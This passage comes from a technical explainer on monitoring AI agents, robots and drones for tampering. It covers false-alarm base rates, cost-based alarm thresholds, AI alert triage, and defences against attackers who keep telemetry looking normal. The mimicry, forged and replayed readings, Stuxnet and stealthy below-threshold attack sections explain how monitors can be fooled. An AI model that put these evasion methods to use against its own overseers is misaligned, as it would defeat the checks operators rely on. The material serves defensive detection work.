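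A runtime check can prevent the first theft only if it finishes before the tool call runs, as SilentCall's monitor is designed to do.

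## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Because tampering is rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Each false alarm takes up someone's time, and on a drone it can lead to a crash. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how often tampering happens and how much harm false alarms and missed attacks each cause.

### The share of alarms that are real

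The chance that an alarm is real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the detector's accuracy. People tend to overlook the rarity, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy after the base rate, which here is the share of all runs that have been tampered with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

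The same use of Bayes' rule gives the share of a detector's alarms that are real:

share of real alarms = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate.

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson showed this by applying the formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. With a perfect detection rate and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 67% of alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to 2%, even with perfect detection.

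Sanna made a similar projection for AI agents, using a detector that caught 93% of tampered traces and flagged about 7.1% of normal ones. The projection assumes 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored. The table adds two lower base rates.

| Backdoored sessions per 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 703 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 709 | 1.3% |
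| 1 | 0.93 | 710 | 0.13% |

Nobody knows the base rate for agents, but one backdoored session in 100 would be a disaster for most operators, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. In the bottom row, analysts would investigate more than 750 false alarms for every true one. For half the alarms to be real at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.1% to about 0.009%.

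Even the 7.1% may be an underestimate. Sanna's detector classified 90.6% of traces correctly, and half the traces were normal. If it caught 93% of the tampered ones, it must have flagged about 12% of the normal ones, which would mean nearly 1,200 false alarms a day.

Very low false-positive rates are possible in some settings. *On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2019) reports a rate of 0.009% for PULSAR, a detector that monitored a working computer system. That still meant about nine false detections a day among 94,000 events. Most machine-learning detectors do much worse. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), their false-positive rates were typically around 1%, and only rarely as low as 0.1%.

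### False alarms per call and per run

To estimate how many false alarms a false-positive rate will produce, the operator needs to know what the detector is counting. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built to catch hidden tool calls wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate calls, so 10,000 legitimate calls would produce 173 false alarms. A busy agent could make that many calls in a day. Replacing the monitor's open-weight judge with OpenAI's gpt-5-nano cut the rate to 0.67%, or 67 false alarms, but gpt-5-nano took almost four times as long.

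If an alarm only sends one call to a reviewer, the alarm rate per call determines the workload. If it stops the agent, the operator needs to know how many runs contain at least one alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activations, on agents under pressure to leak information. At a false-positive rate of 5% per call, 69% of runs would contain a false alarm if the alarms were independent. The actual figure was 59% because false alarms tended to cluster in the same runs. An operator can't calculate this clustering from the rate per call, so they need to test whole runs to set a threshold for stopping agents.

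One threshold can also suit some models much better than others. Sanna's published results for each model imply a false-positive rate of zero for Llama 4 Maverick and about 22% for GPT-5.1. If an operator switched its agents from Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-5.1, its analysts could go from almost no false alarms to more than they could handle.

### A detector that flagged every ordinary workflow

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) shows how badly a detector can misjudge normal work. Del Rosario further trained a language model specialised in security on 80,851 examples, many of them invented attack traces. After this training, the model answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, up from 43%.

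Del Rosario next gave it 30 agent traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to classify each as benign, suspicious or malicious. It cleared none of the 15 benign traces, calling 10 malicious and five suspicious. It mistook querying a database, making a PDF and emailing the report for data theft, and routine software testing and deployment for an attempt to gain extra privileges.

The detector flagged only 9 of the 15 malicious traces (60%) as malicious, a slightly lower rate than for benign traces (67%), so its verdicts did not help the operator tell the two apart. With so few traces, both percentages are rough. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, but even 42% would make the detector useless for automatic blocking.

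A new prompt stated that most business workflows are harmless, gave reports and backups as examples, and included one benign and one malicious trace with the correct answers. The results on the 30 traces were identical to those from the original prompt. Del Rosario concludes that prompting cannot overcome biased training data, but a test of one alternative prompt is weak evidence for such a general claim.

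The training data is still the most likely cause. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of it was about attacks. That seems too high, because nearly a quarter of the examples came from datasets about helpfulness and factual accuracy. But those examples don't show agents doing ordinary work, so the model had few harmless workflows to learn from. Del Rosario proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces but has not yet tested this.

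Testers can also choose the wrong normal runs when they measure false positives. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-positive rate originally came from sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory but the agent had not leaked anything. The researchers later ran 4,160 harmless sessions in which agents looked up facts such as meeting times and emailed an update to their team. They found that the detector was flagging agents that consulted their memory before sending an email, as a good assistant should.

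### How analysts cope with false alarms

Many organisations send alerts to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones to investigate. Estimates of how many alerts these teams receive vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest at close to 1,000, though it also cites reports of more than 10,000. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a typical figure of over 17,000 a week, more than 51% of them false. These totals depend heavily on how each organisation sets its detectors and what it counts as an alert.

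The share of alerts linked to real attacks can be far smaller than the share that analysts label "true". Analysts can label an alert true when there is no attack, for example when a detector correctly spots a password test by the company's own staff. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

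The best evidence from deployed AI agents comes from *ADR* (2026), which describes a detector for agents in a large organisation. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts true and 49% false. The other 17% were true but harmless, mostly caused by the organisation's own security teams testing its defences. The false alerts came largely from complicated but legitimate sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

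A third of the alerts were true, which is better than Sanna's projection. Two automated stages had filtered the sessions before analysts saw them, and the most common true alerts concerned exposed passwords and keys, a fairly frequent problem. The detector would probably do worse if it were used only to find rare backdoors.

False alarms take up analysts' time and erode their trust in the detector. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, the 796 daily alarms in Sanna's projection would keep 33 analysts busy for eight hours each. Axelsson found no experiments on the loss of trust in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Operators may then give even a true alarm only a glance.

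Analysts also reduce their workload by adding exceptions that tell the detector to ignore familiar false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. An exception for an agent that emails a report every Monday could still be in place a year later, when someone hijacks that agent. Giving each exception an expiry date would force somebody to reconsider it.

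### Using AI to sort the alarms

AI agents can take over some of this triage work. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one on 794 security cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. For experienced human analysts, the paper gives ranges of 85% to 90% for real incidents and 70% to 80% for false alarms, but these come from general operational data, not from people working on the same cases.

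If the agent did equally well on the alarms in Sanna's projection, it would pass on about 90 of the 93 true alarms and 187 of the 703 false ones. Of the alarms reaching a person, about 33% would be real, up from 12%. With one backdoored session in 10,000, that share would rise only from 0.13% to about 0.5%.

A more recent study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), found serious weaknesses in AI triage and a promising remedy. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network under attack and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Agents had to search the logs for evidence on each alert, then dismiss it or pass it to a person.

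Of five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.

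Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates an alert and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which cannot see the investigator's private reasoning, challenges that verdict. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and the published scores imply that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

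AIDA did much better than the other methods, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules for detecting web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that ordinary AI triage can fail than that AIDA can tell attacks from harmless activity that looks the same. It also tested attacks on a conventional network, and nobody has yet shown that AIDA works on alarms about tampered agents.

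### Choosing a threshold by cost

An operator can set the threshold by comparing the expected costs of raising an alarm and staying silent. The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times more common the observed score is among tampered runs than among untampered ones. In the earlier example of 100 test runs, 6 of the 10 tampered runs and 9 of the 90 untampered ones had a high score, so *L* is 60% / 10% = 6.

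2. Multiply the odds of tampering before the observation, *b* / (1 − *b*), by *L*. The result is the odds of tampering after it.

3. Raise an alarm if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The cost of a miss is the extra loss that the operator would suffer without the alarm.

Rearranging this gives the rule: raise an alarm when

*L* > (1 − *b*) × cost of a false alarm / (*b* × cost of a miss)

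Suppose one run in 10,000 is tampered with and each false alarm costs $25 of an analyst's time. If a miss costs $100,000, the threshold is 9,999 × 25 / 100,000, or about 2.5, so a high score, with its ratio of 6, should raise an alarm. If a miss costs $5,000, the threshold is about 50, so even a high score isn't worth investigating.

Suppose one run in 10,000 is an attack. Investigating every high score catches it 60% of the time and causes about 1,000 false alarms, which cost $25,000 to investigate. The expected saving is $60,000 if a miss costs $100,000, but only $3,000 if a miss costs $5,000, so investigating every high score is worth the cost only in the first case.

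The rule can recommend investigating every alarm even when almost all of them are false, as in the $100,000 case, where only about one in 1,700 is real. That is correct only if analysts examine the last alarm as carefully as the first. If they would start ignoring alarms, the operator should include the attacks they would miss in the cost of a false alarm, which raises the threshold.

An alarm that arrives after the data has been stolen prevents much less than the full loss from the attack, so the calculation should include only the loss that the alarm could still prevent.

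The inputs are uncertain too. If the base rate is really one in 1,000, the two thresholds fall to about 0.25 and 5. The likelihood ratio usually comes from simulated attacks, which may be easier to detect than real ones. An operator should therefore try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too expensive when attackers are rare, but that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes rules for waiting before responding. For example, three independent high scores have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, enough to justify an alarm in the $5,000 case. But a hijacked agent can keep working for the attacker while the operator waits.

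If nobody can estimate the costs, the operator can start from the number of false alarms the staff can handle. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this method to compare detectors. The researchers capped the false-alarm rate on 1,101 clean runs and chose each detector's most sensitive threshold within that limit. They then measured the false-alarm rate on runs they had not used to set the threshold.

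Verifying that a detector meets a very low limit on false alarms takes many clean runs. Even if it raised no false alarms in 1,101 runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.27%, which would mean 27 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day. An operator who can handle only five a day would need about 6,000 clean test runs with no alarms to be reasonably sure of staying within that limit.

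### When a drone reacts to a false alarm

On a drone, an automatic response can turn a false alarm into an accident. Dash and colleagues measured a milder effect in simulated drone flights with a 15 km/h wind and no attack. Three detectors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of flights. Each alarm triggered recovery manoeuvres, which delayed missions by more than 10% on average.

Their own diagnosis method, which looks at how errors develop over several steps instead of only at the latest step, cut false recoveries to 5% of flights and the average delay to about 1%. They ran only 20 flights per method, so false recoveries fell from three or four to one.

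A more drastic response can cause an accident if it is triggered by mistake. In 2019, a DJI Matrice 200 was flying an automated survey in Inverness when its emergency parachute opened at a height of 100 metres, and the drone came down on the roof of a nearby house. The AAIB, which investigates air accidents in the UK, thought the most likely cause was vibration from a badly attached parachute system. The drone was repaired and fitted with a new parachute system, which also deployed unexpectedly two months later. Investigators couldn't find the cause, according to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 200 V1, unexpected launch of ballistic parachute recovery system*. Neither incident involved a tampering detector, but a tampering alarm that triggered the same equipment would carry the same risks.

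The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) describes two similar cases in *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023). In the first, a drone's automatic system ended the flight about a minute after take-off. The parachute's rope broke, and the drone was destroyed when it hit the forest floor. In the second, a drone released its parachute as soon as it lost its GPS signal, although it was still flying stably and could probably have landed under power. The STSB recommended that drones try to end the flight in a controlled way before they use the parachute.

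Under the cost rule, each response needs its own threshold. Suppose one flight in 10,000 is hijacked and stopping a hijacking saves $50,000. If a needless landing costs $200, the drone should land when the likelihood ratio exceeds 40. If a needless parachute descent wrecks a $20,000 drone, the ratio should exceed 4,000 before the parachute is deployed. The same alarm could therefore justify a landing but not a parachute descent. If people are underneath, the harm from coming down in the wrong place could outweigh all of these costs.

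### Combining signals

An operator can get stronger evidence by combining signals, such as a slow run, a high token count and an unfamiliar tool. If the signals are independent among tampered runs and among untampered runs, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose 50% of tampered runs and 10% of untampered runs are slow, and the same percentages have high token counts. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 5, so if they are independent in this way, their combined ratio is 25.

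But writing more tokens takes longer, so the two signals often have the same cause. Suppose 45% of tampered runs and 8% of normal runs show both signals. The combined ratio is then 45 / 8, or about 5.6, which is hardly better than one signal alone. An operator who multiplied the separate ratios would overestimate the evidence more than fourfold and raise too many alarms.

For scores that an operator averages, a simple formula shows how quickly the benefit disappears. If *k* equally useful scores all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth only

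*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent scores. Ten scores with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Even a hundred are worth slightly less than 2, so adding more measurements of the same thing is mostly wasted effort.

The five triage methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared tended to catch and miss the same attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed the same attack alert about 9 times and caught the same one about 4 times. The actual counts were 26 and 32. The methods shared a model and search tools, so the same alerts tended to be easy or hard for all of them.

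How the operator combines the verdicts also affects the number of missed attacks and false alarms. Escalating an alert if any of the five methods flagged it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 134 for the best single method. But it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, compared with about one for the best single method. Requiring all five to agree would have eliminated the false alarms but missed 193 attack alerts.

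A majority vote can also fail. When Sanna took a majority vote of the six single-model detectors, only 62.8% of the decisions were correct, compared with 89.8% for the one detector trained on all six models. The vote did worse because, on any given trace, the accuracy of five of the six detectors was close to chance.

Adding a detector may not help. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking runs at a threshold strict enough to use for stopping an agent. The best pair of detectors caught 9 at the same false-alarm rate.

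Combining detectors works better when they look at different evidence. In SilentCall's monitor, the classifier reads only the command, but the judge also reads the conversation, so it can clear about nine in ten of the classifier's false alarms. If an invoice agent runs slowly, an unapproved recipient in the gateway's log would be much stronger additional evidence of compromise than a high token count.

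Before relying on a combination of signals, the operator should count how often they occur together in clean runs. If two signals each appear in 10% of clean runs and are independent, they would appear together in about 1%. If they appear together in 8%, the operator should treat them as nearly the same signal.

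## Allowing for attackers who keep telemetry normal

A detector's measured accuracy applies only to the attacks used to test it. An attacker who knows what the operator records can try to keep those records looking normal. In mimicry, the agent serves the attacker while staying within its normal range of behaviour, so its telemetry is accurate but unremarkable. In forgery, the agent behaves abnormally and the attacker replaces its telemetry with false readings.

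Mimicry and forgery need different defences. A second record from an independent device can expose forgery because the two records differ, but it can't expose mimicry because both records correctly show normal behaviour. Unlike forgery, however, mimicry restricts what the attacker can do.

### Mimicry in computer security

The term comes from research on detectors that watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) tested a detector called pH, which learns the short sequences of calls a program normally makes and reacts to unfamiliar ones. TraceAegis later applied a similar idea to agents' tool calls.

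Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file server that was handling hundreds of large downloads. pH detected a ready-made attack on the server. They then worked out a variant with a similarly harmful effect that contained no sequence of calls unfamiliar to pH. Once their software was in place, working out the variant took a few hours.

They checked the variant against the learned sequences but did not run it as a working attack. They also tested only one attack, one server program and one detector. As they acknowledge, their result shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

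The detector recorded the names of calls but not their arguments, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommend recording arguments and error codes too. The invoice agent's trace has the same gap, because it leaves out the email's recipient.

They also recommend keeping the baseline as small and precise as possible. The original attack used three calls that the server never made in normal operation. The hidden variant had to avoid those calls, so the attacker could no longer type commands interactively. A looser baseline, or one that already contained tampered runs, would have given the attacker more freedom.

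Some attacks don't need unusual actions. Wagner and Soto give the example of a compromised email program that changes "is" to "isn't" in some of the chief executive's messages, which takes no extra system calls. They thought such attacks could do only limited harm to the rest of the computer. The danger is greater with an AI agent, because people act on what it writes. A hijacked agent could recommend the wrong supplier while its steps, timing and token counts stay normal.

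### How many observations a small change takes

There is a mathematical limit on how quickly any detector can recognise behaviour that is close to normal. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of observation *x* in normal telemetry, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in tampered telemetry. The divergence *D* is zero if the distributions are identical. At a fixed false-positive rate, the lowest miss rate any detector can achieve after *n* independent observations is roughly *e*^(−*nD*).

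If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, *D* is half the square of the number of standard deviations between their means. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, *D* is 0.1² / 2, or 0.005. The miss rate falls to about 1% when *n* is ln 100 / 0.005, or about 920.

This first-order approximation is optimistic. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the best possible detector would miss about 8% of such attacks after 920 observations. The last column of the table shows how many observations it would need in order to miss only 1%.

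| Shift, in standard deviations | Divergence | Observations needed, by the approximation | Observations needed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 920 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 92,000 | 158,000 |

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, give a matching result for machines. If the detection rate stays fixed, the false-positive rate can fall exponentially as readings accumulate, and how fast it falls depends on half the squared shift in the residuals.

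If an invoice agent's run times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a tenth of a standard deviation is 0.15 seconds. At 20 invoices a day, collecting 1,580 runs would take 79 days. A better algorithm can't shorten this, because the limit applies to every detector that uses the same data.

Recording another field can make detection much faster. The divergences between normal and tampered runs add up across independent measurements, and some fields separate the two completely. If the agent never emails an unapproved address in normal work but does so in every tampered run, one observation of the address is enough to detect tampering.

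### Measuring the harm a hidden attacker can do

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) proposes judging a detector by the harm an attacker can do without setting it off. The paper assumes the attacker controls a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump), knows the detector's model and threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. A detector never catches this attacker at any setting, so AUROC doesn't help compare detectors.

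Their measure compares the greatest harm per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one permits less harm.

Suppose a warehouse robot reports its position once a second, and the detector predicts each position from the previous report. A simple test raises an alarm if any reported position differs from the prediction by more than 0.1 metres. An attacker can then add 0.1 metres of error every second without triggering the alarm.

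A running total, as in CUSUM, sets a tighter limit. Suppose the detector adds the size of each residual, subtracts 0.01 metres each time to allow for normal error, resets negative totals to zero and raises an alarm above 0.3 metres. After *n* readings, the total is at least the sum of the residuals minus 0.01*n*, so if no alarm has sounded, the reported position can be wrong by at most 0.3 + 0.01*n* metres.

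| Time since the attack began | Largest hidden error with the simple test | Largest hidden error with the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 minutes | 60 m | 6.3 m |
| 1 hour | 360 m | 36.3 m |

The threshold is now a bound on damage, which an operator can compare with the width of an aisle or the distance to a person. Guo and colleagues calculated such a bound, 0.02 metres, for their small robot.

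Urbina and colleagues tested the approach on a room-sized water treatment plant. One of its tanks should stop filling at 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1 metres, so a hidden error of more than 0.3 metres in the level sensor spills water. A running-total test could prevent a spill while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes. The simple test could do so only at thresholds that caused many more false alarms. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough for only about three false alarms.

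The controller's design can also limit the harm. In simulations of a power grid, an attacker who controlled an actuator could keep the grid's frequency away from its target under one common type of controller. Another type, which corrects errors that build up over time, brought the frequency back to the target, but the attacker could still cause a large, brief deviation, which may be enough to damage equipment.

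### Where the bound fails

Small harms add up, as the robot's 36-metre error after an hour shows. Acidity built up in the same way at the water plant, where water below pH 5 damages the filters and pipes. A hidden attack could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but took more than five minutes with the best model that Urbina and colleagues tried. The extra time is useful only if someone checks the water by another method before the pH falls that far.

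If an alarm sounds when an invoice agent's payments to new accounts exceed $2,000 a day, an attacker can, without setting it off, steal up to $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in 30 days. A second limit on the monthly total would reduce this loss, but it would also stop some legitimate payments.

Limiting the rate of harm does not protect against a single action that causes serious harm. An agent that emails one password to an attacker stays within any reasonable limit on the number of emails. The operator has to prevent the agent from sending that email or examine its content before it is sent.

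The bound also fails if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. Urbina and colleagues point out that such an attacker can report exactly what the detector expects while driving the machine into a dangerous state. The residuals then contain no sign of the attack, so lowering the threshold only adds false alarms.

### Finding a detector's weak spots

An attacker who controls several sensors can change their readings together so that they still agree. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to decide which combinations of sources an operator should check first.

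This score, the task-conditioned visibility margin, is the smallest amount of evidence that a small manipulation must leave for each unit of harm it does. The operator calculates it by working out how small changes in the chosen sources would affect the detector's residuals and the decision that depends on those sources. If the margin is zero, a small change can alter the decision while the residuals, to a first approximation, stay the same.

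Chebolu and colleagues used data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. Software used the readings to judge the condition of four parts, including a pump and a cooler. An anomaly detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor, with a false-positive rate of 3.18%. But across groups of one to four sensors, the detector had a blind spot in 64.7% of the combinations of sensor group and decision.

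The danger depended heavily on which decision was being made. For one pair of sensors, the margin was about 450 times smaller for judging the accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure, than for judging the cooler. An operator who checks only whether a detector notices changes in a sensor could therefore miss the decisions that need the most protection.

The researchers next tested whether the margin helps an operator with little time for checking. In 94 of their 680 cases, an attack could make a faulty part look healthier without triggering an alarm. The table shows how many of the 94 an operator would typically find.

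| Order of checking | Found in 10 checks | Found in 25 checks | Found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Greatest effect on the decision | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Smallest margin | 4 | 9 | 15 |

The margin was useful for the first few checks, but a simpler ranking by effect on the decision did equally well. By 100 checks, neither did much better than random order. The margin's main advantage is that it also shows which changes the detector can't detect, so the operator knows where another measurement would help.

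A second dataset, on crop yields, showed the value of such measurements. Its five sources, such as rainfall and fertiliser use, form 31 possible groups, six of which had harmful blind spots. An independent check on fertiliser reduced the six to two, and a further check on the area planted eliminated both.

The method works best for small changes. Across all the hydraulic cases and attacks, the margin had almost no correlation with the harm done, so an operator can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Nobody has yet applied the method to the telemetry of an AI agent, where a small change to a tool call or a document would be harder to define.

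### Stuxnet and forged readings

Stuxnet was malware built to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions that attacked in different ways.

The earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The replayed readings went to the control room's screens and would also have gone to any automatic alarm software. A more sensitive threshold would not have helped, because the readings were real measurements from a normal period.

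The later version, introduced in 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It suspended the normal control program, so the stored speed stopped updating. The frozen value would have looked right because the centrifuges normally run at a constant speed. Langner found that this version didn't replay recordings, although people often say that it also did so.

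The Stuxnet attackers did not falsify every sign of the attack. Langner argues that staff who took off their ear protection could have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again. In Langner's laboratory, a monitoring computer infected with Stuxnet contacted the controllers every five seconds, and a specialist would have recognised the resulting network traffic as an attack. It is unclear whether Natanz used the monitoring software on that computer for its centrifuge motors.

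Operators of AI agents depend on reported measurements, just as operators of the equipment Stuxnet sabotaged did. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) forged robot telemetry that passed four statistical checks in 87% to 100% of trials.

### Measurements the agent does not control

The most direct defence against forgery is a measurement from a device that the agent can't alter. For a software agent, this can be the gateway that logs its tool calls. For a robot, it can be a ceiling camera or a light beam that counts trips through a doorway.

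These devices also make mistakes. If the beam misses 1% of trips, then on a day with 40 trips it has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one. An operator who ignores one-trip differences between the beam's count and the robot's will have fewer false alarms, but an attacker could then hide one trip a day.

The two records also have to be independent. If one administrator's password gives access to both the robot and the camera, an attacker who steals it can falsify both records. Putting the devices on separate networks with separate administrators takes money and staff time, so an operator may do this only for the measurements that matter most to safety.

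Shen and colleagues suggest having a trusted chip at the sensor sign and number each reading. Software on the robot then couldn't forge a reading or pass off an old one as new. They don't test this or estimate its cost. A signature can't prove that the sensor measured the right thing, because an attacker can physically manipulate what it senses. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of heating the area around a temperature sensor. Similarly, a satellite receiver would sign a false position if it received a false signal.

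### Unpredictable challenges

Replayed readings come from a real machine, so plausibility checks can fail completely. Weerakkody and colleagues note that, under certain control methods, the detection rate for a replay attack eventually falls to the false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

*Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes physical watermarking, which makes current readings distinguishable from old ones.

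1. The controller adds a small, secret random change to each command. A drone might tilt very slightly to the left or right of its intended course.

2. The machine responds, so the changes should appear in the sensor readings.

3. The detector compares the readings with the recent random changes. Replayed readings contain the response to earlier changes, so they don't match.

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but disturbs the machine more. Suppose the random changes move a drone's readings by a tenth of the standard deviation of their normal noise. Detecting that the response is missing then takes about (2.8 / 0.1)², or 780, readings by the formula used for latency, which is 78 seconds at ten readings a second. Tripling the size of the changes cuts the time to about 9 seconds but multiplies the variance of the unwanted motion by nine.

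Weerakkody and colleagues simulated the method on a system of four water tanks. In one demonstration, with the detector's false-positive rate at 5%, the watermark raised the control cost, which combines water-level errors and pump effort, by 30%. Operators of a plant with thin margins might not accept that increase all the time. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) frames the choice as finding the watermark with the best chance of detection within a set limit on lost performance.

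Most of this theory assumes that a machine responds linearly to commands, but drones and robots often don't. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to nonlinear systems and gives conditions under which an operator can guarantee a certain level of both detection and control.

Watermarking fails if the attacker can read the commands, which reveal the secret changes. It also fails if the attacker understands the machine well enough to add a false error to live readings, because those readings still contain the correct response to the watermark.

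Weerakkody and colleagues propose a further defence for that case, which connects extra sensors to the machine through a subsystem that keeps changing in secret. In simulation, it easily detected an attacker who didn't know how the subsystem was changing, but it was useless against one who did. It also doubled the system's state variables from four to eight and its sensors from two to four.

Operators of software agents can use the same idea by including a new random number in a request and requiring the tool to return it in a signed reply. An old reply would contain the wrong number. The correct number proves only that the reply is recent. Like watermarking, this check doesn't protect against mimicry, because a hijacked agent can return the correct number and still carry out the attacker's task.

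### Checks on outcomes

Attackers usually want to change something in the outside world, so checking an agent's results there can reveal both mimicry and forgery. For example, a company can compare its invoice agent's log with the bank statement and ask suppliers whether they received payment.

Some of the clearest signs of trouble at Natanz came from outcomes. According to an article on the mailing list Information Security News, Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 installed. Surveillance cameras outside the centrifuge halls recorded workers removing many more, later estimated at between 1,000 and 2,000 in a few months. The cameras belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring programme and didn't depend on the plant's control system.

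In their preliminary assessment, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they thought the machines' usual unreliability would explain.

Inspectors could tell from the centrifuge replacements that something was wrong, but not what. According to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, the cause apparently puzzled the Iranian technicians as much as the inspectors. The number of centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed is still uncertain. Langner points out that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

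Attackers can also keep outcomes close to normal. Langner argues that Stuxnet's creators could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, so that the failures would look like the plant's usual ones. Tampering of this kind is easier to hide when ordinary failures are common, so an operator who reduces them also makes it easier to detect.

The main drawback of outcome checks is delay. At Natanz, the centrifuges had already broken by the time anyone could count them. More frequent checks limit how much harm can build up. In the warehouse example, a ceiling camera that corrects the robot's position once a minute would limit the hidden error to about 0.9 metres, instead of 36 metres after an hour. Checking the bank statement every day instead of every month would limit a hidden thief to $2,000 instead of $60,000, if the check can recognise a fraudulent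 payment.

Outcome checks work poorly against information theft, because the owner still has the original and may never see what the thief does with the copy. An operator can plant a fake password and watch for attempts to use it, but this reveals only thieves who try that password. For real passwords and confidential files, limiting what the agent can read is safer than relying on a later check.

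## Confirming an alarm and responding to it

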